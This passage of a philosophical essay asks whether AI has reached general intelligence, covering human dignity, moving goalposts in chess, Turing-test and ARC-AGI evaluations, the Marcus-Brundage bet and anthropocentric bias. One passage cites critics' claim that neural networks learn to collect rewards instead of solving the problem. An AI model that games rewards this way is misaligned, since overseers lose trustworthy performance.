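The alien is much less puzzling if we stop using humans as the standard. In Legg and Hutter's formula, a radio is as good as a body if it lets the alien receive information and act on it. The alien's score depends on how well it does, and adapting to feedback raises that score. Conner thinks this ability to adapt is what people who ask for a body really want. Legg and Hutter criticised rival tests for being passive, because success in the real world takes more than "an insightful spectator". By their measure, a general intelligence has to interact with something, but it doesn't need arms or legs. If Story is right, Chen and colleagues should therefore change their definition but can keep their conclusion about bodies.

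A need for a body wouldn't make humans unique in any case. Squirrels have bodies, and engineers can give a machine one.

### Copies and second chances

If machines can match us at any task, whatever makes humans special must be something other than our ability to do tasks. Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, asked in a 2024 talk what humans would still be for if AI turned out well and could do nearly everything as well as we can. He predicted that within years AI of the current kind would match the best humans at any contest with suitably objective rules and enough examples of play, but he added that we might care about more than such contests.

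Aaronson gives the Beatles as one example. If an AI wrote 5,000 more songs that sounded like "Yesterday" and "Hey Jude", most people would say that it had matched only the band's technique, not their ideas about where music should go next. Aaronson thinks the Beatles also changed the standards by which people judge songs, and he doesn't rule out that an AI could do the same. But he noticed that he never wanted to frame any of the pictures he made with AI, however good, because he could get a thousand more on the same subject by refreshing the page. Since users can always rewind the AI and try again, it never commits to anything, whereas an author spends years on one book that she could have spent on another.

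Aaronson admits that this is unfair to the machine. If we all agreed not to look at the other 10,000 things it could have made, it might impose its taste on the world as human geniuses have. He is predicting how our intuitions will develop, and if he is right, our frailty and mortality will be the main things that make us special once machines have overtaken us elsewhere. His poem *We Are the God of the Gaps* ends similarly, with machines ahead in every possible ranking and humans left with only what nobody can rank.

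He also asks what it would mean to murder an AI when thousands of copies of it exist on various servers. Killing a person is simpler because people have no copies, though perhaps only because we don't yet know how to make them. If engineers could scan a brain in enough detail, they might be able to back up people too.

Aaronson's tentative answer comes from quantum mechanics. The no-cloning theorem says that nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state generally destroys the original. Whether this prevents people from being copied depends on how brains work. If your identity lies entirely in your neurons and their connections, a copy can leave out the quantum details. If it depends on details at the level of molecules, nobody could ever duplicate you. Aaronson doesn't claim to know which is true.

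Ben Standeven, a reader of Aaronson's blog, objected that an AI taught to value things it can't copy would value bacteria and quantum computers as much as humans. Aaronson replied that he values intelligent behaviour that is thoroughly bound up with whatever makes it impossible to copy. Attaching a random quantum gadget to an ordinary AI would not be enough, since engineers could unplug the gadget and copy the rest.

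A reader called Signer pointed out that people survive the loss of a few neurons, so their identity can't depend on every detail. Aaronson compared people to Stradivarius violins. A scratch doesn't make a Stradivarius worthless, even if nobody today can make a violin that sounds like one. Signer answered that if the scratched violin is still the same violin, a copy that is accurate to within a scratch should be the same violin too. Signer's argument seems stronger, because the theorem as Aaronson states it rules out only perfect copies, though we may never be able to make even an approximate copy of a person.

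A more basic problem with making uncopyability the source of our worth is that people would still matter if they could be copied. If someone duplicated a woman overnight, killing either of the two women in the morning would still be murder, and neither would be much consoled by the other's survival. Being impossible to copy may still help explain why nothing can make up for a death. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, also found his link between specialness and unclonability odd.

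Aaronson's argument for human specialness could also apply to some machines. He wants AIs to defer to beings that can't be backed up because "they only get one chance", and he denies that this is prejudice in favour of biological beings. He mentions a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, that for now we should build powerful AIs only on noisy analogue hardware, which would make them hard to copy. Such a machine would share whatever specialness Aaronson's argument gives humans.

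### Dignity that rests on reason

Some moral traditions can't separate human worth from intelligence so easily, because they base human worth on reason. Immanuel Kant's is the most influential modern example. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished things with a price, which we can replace with something equivalent, from beings with dignity, which have no equivalent. He thought that rational beings have dignity because they can act on moral laws they give themselves, and that we must never treat them merely as means. If a machine can reason, a Kantian seems forced to accept either that the machine has dignity too or that human dignity comes from something other than reason.

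Kantians can reply that humans are special because they are capable of morality, not because they are generally intelligent. Kant held that skill and diligence have a "market price", and that only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. A model that proves theorems has shown skill. To have dignity in Kant's sense, it would also need the capacity to do something because it is right, which no mathematics benchmark tests. This reply is faithful to Kant, but his followers must still find a way to tell whether a machine that keeps its promises does so out of duty, and Kant doubted that we could ever be certain of this even in people.

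People who ground human dignity in reason could accept that a reasoning machine has dignity too. Kant wrote about rational beings in general, not just humans, and he speculated about the inhabitants of other planets. Adding more such beings would not reduce anyone's dignity, because there is no fixed amount of it to share. The view does raise a practical difficulty, since companies copy their models, sell the models' work and retire them when a better version comes along, which would be a dreadful way to treat beings with dignity.

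Jews and Christians face a similar choice over the verse in Genesis which says that God created humans in his own image. Aquinas located the image in the intellect. He concluded that angels, whose intellects are more perfect, bear it more fully than humans do, so even on his reading the image was never exclusively human. Thomists would add that no machine has an intellect in their sense. Others read the verse as describing a relationship, or as giving humans a job, since God goes on to put them in charge of the animals. The Protestant theologian Karl Barth defended a relational reading in the 1940s, so that approach didn't originate as a response to systems like ChatGPT. An intelligent machine poses little threat to either reading, because humans don't need to be the most intelligent to have the relationship or hold the job.

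In *A blooming tree*, the writer Nathan Schneider draws on Augustine to say that we shouldn't base our value on what we think makes us superior, because superiority usually turns out to be "illusory, or transient at best". He thinks the worst such ideas are those used to draw lines that justify cruelty.

Traditions that base human dignity on reason had a difficulty long before there were machines, because newborn babies can't reason. A newborn can't follow a moral law or hold a conversation, and an adult pig is better at solving problems. Yet hardly anyone in these traditions thinks we may treat a baby merely as a means. A baby's dignity therefore can't depend on how well it reasons now.

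One answer is that babies will be able to reason later. Potential is a weak basis by itself, since we don't let medical students operate just because they may become surgeons. It also leaves out children with brain damage so severe that they will never reason. A better answer for these traditions is that every human belongs to a kind of being whose nature is to reason, even if illness or age prevents some from doing so. The Vatican's 2025 note on AI takes the related view that a person's worth doesn't depend on cognitive achievements and remains intact in those who can't exercise their abilities. The argument from human nature covers all babies, but its defenders have to explain why an individual's standing should depend on what others of its kind can do.

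Other people stop treating reason as the basis of moral status and say, with Bentham, that a baby matters because it can suffer and because its life can go well or badly for it. This view covers most babies without appealing to the rest of the species. It also covers pigs, so anyone who accepts it has to give up the idea that only humans matter, but can still believe that humans matter more.

None of these answers makes a baby's worth depend on the baby being more intelligent than something else. If any of them is right, humans keep their dignity even if a machine is generally intelligent, though a machine that could reason morally or suffer might also have a claim to moral status.

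Bill Benzon, another reader of Aaronson's blog, thinks we may not need an answer. He quoted a 1990 essay in which he and David Hays wrote that people find it hard to say "I'm important" without adding "because". They expected technology eventually to invalidate every claim that follows the "because". That is plausible for claims about what only humans can do, but much less plausible for "because I can suffer", which would remain true of us even if machines could suffer too.

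## When raising the test is fair and when it is evasion

If technology invalidates one reason people give for their own importance, they can find another. Many AI researchers think that tests of machine intelligence have followed the same pattern. A sceptic says that a task requires intelligence, a machine does it, and the sceptic decides that the task never required intelligence. Researchers call this the AI effect, and those who think machines already have general intelligence often cite it to argue that no evidence would satisfy their opponents.

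### What Tesler, Brooks and McCorduck said

Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler made a remark that Douglas Hofstadter made famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's wording is about which problems belong to a research field, and a field can drop solved problems for mundane reasons. Only Tesler's own wording is an accusation that people change what they count as intelligence.

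The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that every time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, "it stops being magical" and people call it just a computation. On his account, people withdraw credit from a machine when someone explains how it works, which may be long after it first succeeds.

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described two patterns in the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*. Whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said "that's not thinking". The second pattern, which she called an "odd paradox", was that other fields absorbed the successful programs and left AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. This can happen without prejudice, since a bank that buys a program to catch fraud will naturally think of it as fraud detection rather than AI.

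None of the three counted how often a critic changed his mind. The people who dismissed checkers may not have been the people who later dismissed chess, and a crowd can seem to move the goalposts while everyone in it stands still. To convict a particular doubter of evasion, we need to compare what he said before the result with what he said after it. Four questions help:

- Did people offer the old test as sufficient for intelligence, or only as a sign of it?
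- Did they announce the revision before a machine passed?
- Could ordinary people pass the new test?
- Has the doubter said at what point he would concede?

Passing a test can stop being good evidence of intelligence once we learn how it was done, just as a wall of books stops suggesting that its owner reads once we learn that he bought them as decoration. Revising a test after the result is more suspicious than revising it before, because the doubter then knows which conclusion he has to avoid, but he may also have learned something from the result. If ordinary people would fail the new test, passing it can't be necessary for general intelligence, because we already consider those people generally intelligent.

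A doubter who doesn't say what would change their mind isn't always evading the evidence. Feser's and Searle's arguments, for example, never depended on how well machines perform.

### Chess

In a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that a machine that played well would force people either to admit that mechanised thinking was possible or to narrow their idea of thinking. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs, wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk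 about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could not talk about poetry or anything else. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when the machine won a single game. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't, because a machine could bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". A year later Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, used the same comparison in the same newspaper to argue the opposite. He said that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

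Both could be right, since McDermott was defending the claim that Deep Blue thought about chess, which is much narrower than saying it was generally intelligent. In people, chess seemed to draw on planning, memory and judgement that would be useful elsewhere, so the earlier writers expected a machine that mastered chess to be good at much else. Deep Blue showed that this inference fails for machines.

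Hofstadter's revision came after the result, which looks bad, but he was correcting a factual belief that had proved false. Every human also meets his new demand, that a machine should be able to do something besides play chess, whereas hardly any human could have beaten Kasparov. He also let later evidence shake his doubts, saying in 2023 that language models had upset his core beliefs about how far machines were from human thought.

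A critic who dismissed Deep Blue as "just a computation" had a weaker case. Brooks's complaint applies fully to him unless he can explain why a computation can't be intelligent, and that explanation would have been equally valid before the match.

### The Turing test

The imitation game is a harder case for doubters, because Turing offered success in it as sufficient. He accepted that a machine might think and still lose, but he thought that if a machine played well, nobody needed to worry that it thought differently from us.

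The best evidence that machines now play the imitation game well comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each.

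Some of the language models received only background such as recent news and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. As a check, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

| System | How often interrogators took it for the human | How often they identified the real human |
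|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

GPT-4.5 met Turing's standard, that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, even without a persona. But ELIZA missed it by only seven points and did slightly better than GPT-4o, a far more capable system. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, partly by having it hide what it knew, but didn't make it more intelligent. A test that ranks systems this way isn't a good measure of intelligence.

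Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone can't win the game, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. They are right, but they also agree that the test measures how humanlike a machine is and doesn't measure intelligence directly. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When interrogators cited a witness's ignorance as the reason for their verdict, they tended to be right.

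Doubters can therefore give a good reason for no longer treating the test as sufficient, and many gave it long before 2025. Keith Gunderson objected in the 1960s that winning the game needn't show thought. In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that answers from an enormous table, which is essentially Maudlin's example. Practical evidence came in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman won an official pass at a live competition while lacking most human cognitive skills (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*).

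In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a stricter version of the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, judges interview each candidate for two hours instead of five minutes, and real people compete alongside the machine. This replacement is also fair, because Kapor set it more than twenty years before GPT-4.5, ordinary people can pass it, and he has to pay if a machine does. Doubters deserve suspicion if they used to cite machines' failures at the five-minute test as proof that machines couldn't think, then lost interest in that test in 2025.

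### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the tests. ARC Prize has replaced the puzzles twice, which critics could easily take for a clear example of the AI effect.

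The early score for version 2 comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026.

| Version | Released | Human results | Early machine score | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Crowd workers averaged about 77% | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Test-takers averaged about 60%, and people could solve every task | 24.03% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95.8% |
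| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | People could solve every environment | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% |

The dates mostly clear the organisers of evasion. They previewed the third version in the summer of 2025 (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*), when no machine was close to finishing the second. They were recruiting an engineer for a fourth version by April 2026 (onpagenews, *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark*, 2026), when the best models scored below 1% on the third.

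Ordinary people can do the puzzles, though "humans score 100%" needs some care. For version 2, the organisers tested more than 400 people in San Diego. AI Engineer, in notes on a conference talk, points out that people could solve every task but that not every person solved every task. Version 3 is stricter still, because it also measures how many moves a player needs to work out each game. The Decoder gives the formula for each level:

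score = (human's moves ÷ machine's moves)²

A machine that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 scores 1%, and one that takes fewer moves than the human gets no bonus. At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player took 10 moves and a more typical one took 15, the typical player would score only 44% by the same formula. The early comparison of 100% for humans with less than 1% for machines therefore exaggerated the gap, though a gap that large would have remained under a more lenient formula.

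The scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in early July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later, and Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, to different harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

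OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than it was. In one game where no frontier model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

The request was reasonable, even though it came from a company asking for an easier test of its own product. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The organisers had a good reason to ban custom harnesses at the launch. With a harness built by hand for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the credit belonged largely to whoever built the harness. But the Provider Adapter contains no hints about particular games.

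Even so, the two figures measure different things, and people soon mixed them up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW itself had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. In the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than at full effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize now reports both results and thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. On 17 November GPT-6.2 reached 100%, though the results page doesn't list the harness used.

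After the Astra result, ARC Prize said it had made clear at the launch that scoring near the maximum would not be "proof of achieving AGI". This caveat is fair, since the games are far simpler than most of life and the organisers made it in advance. Their publicity was less careful, though. In the spring, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributed the claim in its title to the foundation. A warning is weaker than proof, but readers could understandably expect a perfect score to mean more than the foundation now says it does.

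The organisers have also admitted a mistake that a determined sceptic might have hidden. They had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games, but Astra's efficient play proved them wrong.

In December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 became the first model to do well on version 1 of his test, Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can make up tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. By that standard, he can fairly keep replacing the test, because each new version is another attempt to find such tasks. The standard also limits what he can put in the next version. ARC Prize is considering how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Regular people can't redesign their own brains, and few of them make discoveries, so a machine could fail such a test and still meet Chollet's standard.

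### The ten tasks

Gary Marcus has been more specific than most sceptics. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and a panel of judges will decide how many of them AI can do by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can do eight, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

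They sort the tasks by the kind of person who could do them:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults (four) | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts (two) | Write sound legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
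| The most proficient people (four) | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Marcus's bet with Brundage is admirably clear about what would count, and Marcus committed to it long before Astra. They agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. They don't require one program to do everything without adjustment, since a person also needs to prepare before writing a screenplay. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and later narrowed the task about proofs after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. Both changes made the bet easier for Brundage to win.

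But no ordinary person could pass the test. Even a machine that did all six tasks in the first two groups would need two from the last group to reach the required eight. A reader commented under the bet that writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries verged on superintelligence. In January 2025, forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They also gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

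Marcus (2022) set a lower bar than he does now. He offered Elon Musk a bet that required a machine to meet only three of five benchmarks: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing long bug-free programs and formalising proofs. A machine that managed the film, the novel and the programs would have met that standard, but it would now have only three of the eight tasks it needs. Marcus raised the bar before any machine had cleared the old one, which counts in his favour, but the new one is still a poor standard for general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

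Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of a more recent shift of the goalposts. Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which scores machines from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Forrester says he then shifted the debate to the ten tasks. The list is ten months older than the definition, so Marcus didn't invent it to get round a good score. But he had a standard based on a well-educated adult available, and he pointed to a harder one when he answered Huang in September.

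That use of the list is also illogical, because success on eight tasks can be strong evidence of general intelligence without being necessary for it. An Olympic medal is strong evidence that someone is fit, but most fit people have never won one.

On 3 September Marcus said the score was zero as far as he knew, but he is a party to the bet and the judges haven't ruled. Some of the autumn's work looks relevant. Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly, though they were much simpler than most video games on sale. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture might count as a discovery of the required quality if it stands up. The judges can also give credit for a task nobody has attempted if they think AI could do it at a modest cost, defined in the bet as about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The official count could therefore rise suddenly from zero at the end of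 2027.

### Lowering the bar

People can also change a standard so that a machine qualifies. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines after each advance to keep the two separate, and that AI companies are now trying to erase it.

The example that attracted the most attention is Jensen Huang's, from March 2026. Kahn reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman, not Huang, proposed the definition, asking whether AI could start and grow a technology company worth a billion dollars within the next five to twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. He then made the task easier by remarking that Fridman had said a billion but hadn't said forever.

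Here the four questions count against Huang, who made the claim. Nobody before Fridman had proposed that founding a company was sufficient for general intelligence, and it is a bad test because it covers only one kind of work. Huang changed the terms in the same conversation in which he declared that AI had met them. The test is also too hard, since hardly any human could build a billion-dollar company. Huang named nothing that would make him withdraw the claim. Even on his own terms, he was describing something he thought AI could do, not something it had done. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes an analyst who said in September that until a person with a model, or an agent alone, builds such a business, "it's a hypothetical".

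By then Huang had dropped the billion dollars, though his new announcement mentioned that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Weeks earlier, on Nvidia's earnings call for the quarter that ended in August, he had called the AGI milestone senseless, according to TechSpot. If he believed that, he had little reason to announce that somebody had reached it, unless the announcement served another purpose.

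Microsoft used a high bar for AGI and a low one in the same year. The $100 billion profit threshold in its contract with OpenAI reportedly dates from 2023, as Kahn recounts. That same year, its researchers published a paper saying it was reasonable to view GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of AGI. The high threshold suited Microsoft because its rights to OpenAI's technology stopped short of AGI. The paper, which critics accused of hype, made GPT-4 sound more impressive.

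Until 27 April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have ended the payments it owed once it was officially at AGI. Under the new agreement, they run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* treats it as significant that Greg Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" 129 days later. The timing is weak evidence, since the old deal gave OpenAI a stronger financial reason to declare AGI than the new one does. The newsletter makes a better point when it notes that Astra's launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Of all the company's tests, GDPval comes closest to the definition of AGI in its Charter. A company that wanted people to check its claim would have published a score, even though a good one wouldn't have proved that Astra meets the definition.

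In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus extend the complaint to Chen and colleagues' article in *Nature*. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that recent writers have weakened it to success on benchmarks, often as commercial incentives grew. This criticism is fair to companies that announce AGI on the basis of benchmark scores. It is less fair to Chen and colleagues, who require a machine to do nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can do and cite many kinds of evidence besides benchmarks. The original definitions were also not uniformly more demanding, since a machine could have met Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition and still failed the test that Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse others of lowering.

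## Whether the same behaviour is equal evidence in a person and a machine

People who agree on a test can still disagree about what the result means. If a child and a language model both explain correctly why ice floats, many people will credit the child with understanding and the model with a good imitation. Chen and colleagues consider this a double standard, because we judge other people by what they say and do and should judge machines the same way. This charge is strongest when machines fail. Critics reply that we know other things about people that make human behaviour better evidence, an argument that is strongest when machines succeed.

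### When a capable system fails

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use psychologists' distinction between performance, which is how well someone does on a task, and competence, which is the capacity to do it well under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the subject but panics in the exam performs badly despite having it. Psychologists look for both possibilities, but according to Millière and Rathkopf, AI researchers look almost exclusively for success without competence. When a model succeeds, they ask whether it really has the ability, but when it fails, they tend to conclude that it doesn't.

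Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks side factors that can stop a competent system from performing. In one of their examples, researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that models often did better by the second method. Answering questions about grammar is a different skill from following it, and a person can speak fluently without being able to define a participle.

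A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation before answering. Many people who can't multiply two large numbers in their heads can do it with pen and paper. Similarly, models often fail when they have to answer immediately and succeed when they can write out intermediate steps. In one experiment, a model was given a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars, and it had to identify what was too big. The model could refine its internal state repeatedly before answering. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", but after more rounds, with nothing else changed, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

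An unfair comparison from 2022 shows how easily researchers can miss such factors. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets is holding are rusty", where a verb must agree with a distant noun. The people did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no introduction to the task. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, and they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. Those models are long out of date, but researchers can still make the same mistake. The dispute over harnesses in ARC-AGI-3 was also about whether the machine took the test under the same conditions as the people.

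Someone determined to defend a machine could excuse every failure this way, so we need a limit. A reasonable limit is that the missing aid must not supply the ability being tested. Pen and paper are a fair aid in a test of multiplication, but a calculator isn't.

This limit is harder to apply to a dispute about analogies. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which models did badly unless they could run a program to count. People have to count too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

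Millière and Rathkopf think that trouble with counting could explain the result, and they may be right. If so, the result would not be evidence against the claim that the models could reason by analogy, but it would still be some evidence against the claim that they had general intelligence, because a general intelligence should be able to count.

### When a machine succeeds in its own way

Millière and Rathkopf also describe a bias against machines' successes, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism". It is the tendency to decide that a machine lacks real competence because it reaches its answers, however good, by a different process from ours. If a network had learned a general method for adding numbers that no human uses, they think it would be absurd to deny that it can add. People also add in different ways. To add 48 and 37, one person carries a ten while another adds 50 and takes away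 2, and we accept that both are doing arithmetic.

They do care about some differences in mechanism. In their view, a program that stored a huge list of sums and their answers would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't do a sum that wasn't on the list. Their standard is whether the process is general and flexible enough to handle new cases. This is a better standard than resemblance to humans because it explains why the mechanism is relevant.

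They consider the objection that human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking in language, and that models learned from human text, so we should measure models against ourselves. They agree that we have to start there, but they object to turning the starting point into a requirement, especially one about what a thinker is made of. If we define an ability so that only neurons can have it, there is no reason to test a silicon machine for it.

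### Comparing machines with ideal people

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the related error of measuring other minds against an exaggerated idea of our own. Buckner first described it in research on animals, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. Chimpanzees can take account of what a rival sees when competing with it, but they have largely failed to do so in cooperative tasks. Sceptics say a real theory of mind requires reasoning about mental states across very different situations.

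Buckner points out that Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic, has conceded that people don't use this ability in most of their everyday dealings with one another. The sceptics also assumed that children of about five would pass certain experiments that chimpanzees would fail, though many of those experiments had never been carried out with children.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, finds the same bias in common complaints about deep neural networks. Critics say that the networks need too much data, that tiny changes to an image can fool them, that nobody can see how they reach their decisions, and that they learn to collect rewards instead of solving the problem. Buckner replies that people share more of these faults than they like to think. We can't see how we reach many of our own decisions, and people are notorious for chasing rewards and neglecting the task,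 as when a school drills its pupils for an exam instead of teaching the subject.

Buckner's reply is less convincing about data. AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner argues that human learning involves more examples than common sense supposes, and Lee may well have learned many things from each game, but the machine still played at least 2,000 times as many. A fair comparison can favour the human, and Buckner did not claim to have shown that networks think as we do. He also left language out of the article, so it doesn't directly concern systems such as Astra.

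The warning against comparing machines with idealised humans applies more widely, though. Anyone who says a machine must write a Pulitzer-calibre book to count as generally intelligent is treating a tiny minority of people as the human standard.

### A machine with every reply written down

None of this shows that a machine's success is as good a sign of intelligence as a person's. The classic argument that it isn't comes from Block. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine whose programmers have stored every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies make sense. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After each further message, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine can chat sensibly for an hour about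 anything, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it displays is its programmers'.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. Anyone watching only one board would think he was a genius. Once we learn his method, which he found in a comic book, his brilliant moves are no evidence of his ability at chess.

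Block rejects mechanistic chauvinism. He imagines that we trade with Martians, read their journals and enjoy their films, and then discover that their minds work very differently from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they were unintelligent. He requires only that intelligent behaviour not come from certain kinds of process, such as looking up a stored reply. He also allows that engineers could build a machine that learned and solved problems for itself, and that its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents had a lot to do with it. Block therefore agrees with Millière and Rathkopf that a system can be competent even if its method is unfamiliar, but not if it only looks up stored answers.

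Nobody could build the table. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If an unintelligent machine could in principle hold a sensible conversation, then intelligence can't simply be the capacity to hold one.

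*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to accept if the machine converses as well as Block supposes. His example seems to show that a machine can behave intelligently without being intelligent.

The lookup-table thought experiment doesn't show that language models behave intelligently without being intelligent. A table with a reply for every possible conversation would be far too large for an actual machine, so we can rule it out. By LeCun's estimate, a typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens. It can't have stored replies for more than a minute fraction of possible conversations, so it has to compose replies to the rest. It may compose them stupidly, or rely heavily on what other people have written, but we need evidence about the model to find that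 out.

### Knowing where an answer came from

Tim Maudlin, who used the table against Chen and colleagues at Daily Nous, also made a more practical argument. He says we understand intelligence first from our own case and attribute it to others when we have good reason to believe that they are doing something appropriately similar. On his view, it therefore helps to know that an answer came from a human being, and it helps more to know that she didn't have a phone. A glance is normally enough to tell that fruit in a grocer's shop grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if many people had spent a lot of time making things that look like fruit. Maudlin calls this "proper confirmation-theoretic reasoning" rather than bias. The phrase means taking account of everything we know when we weigh evidence.

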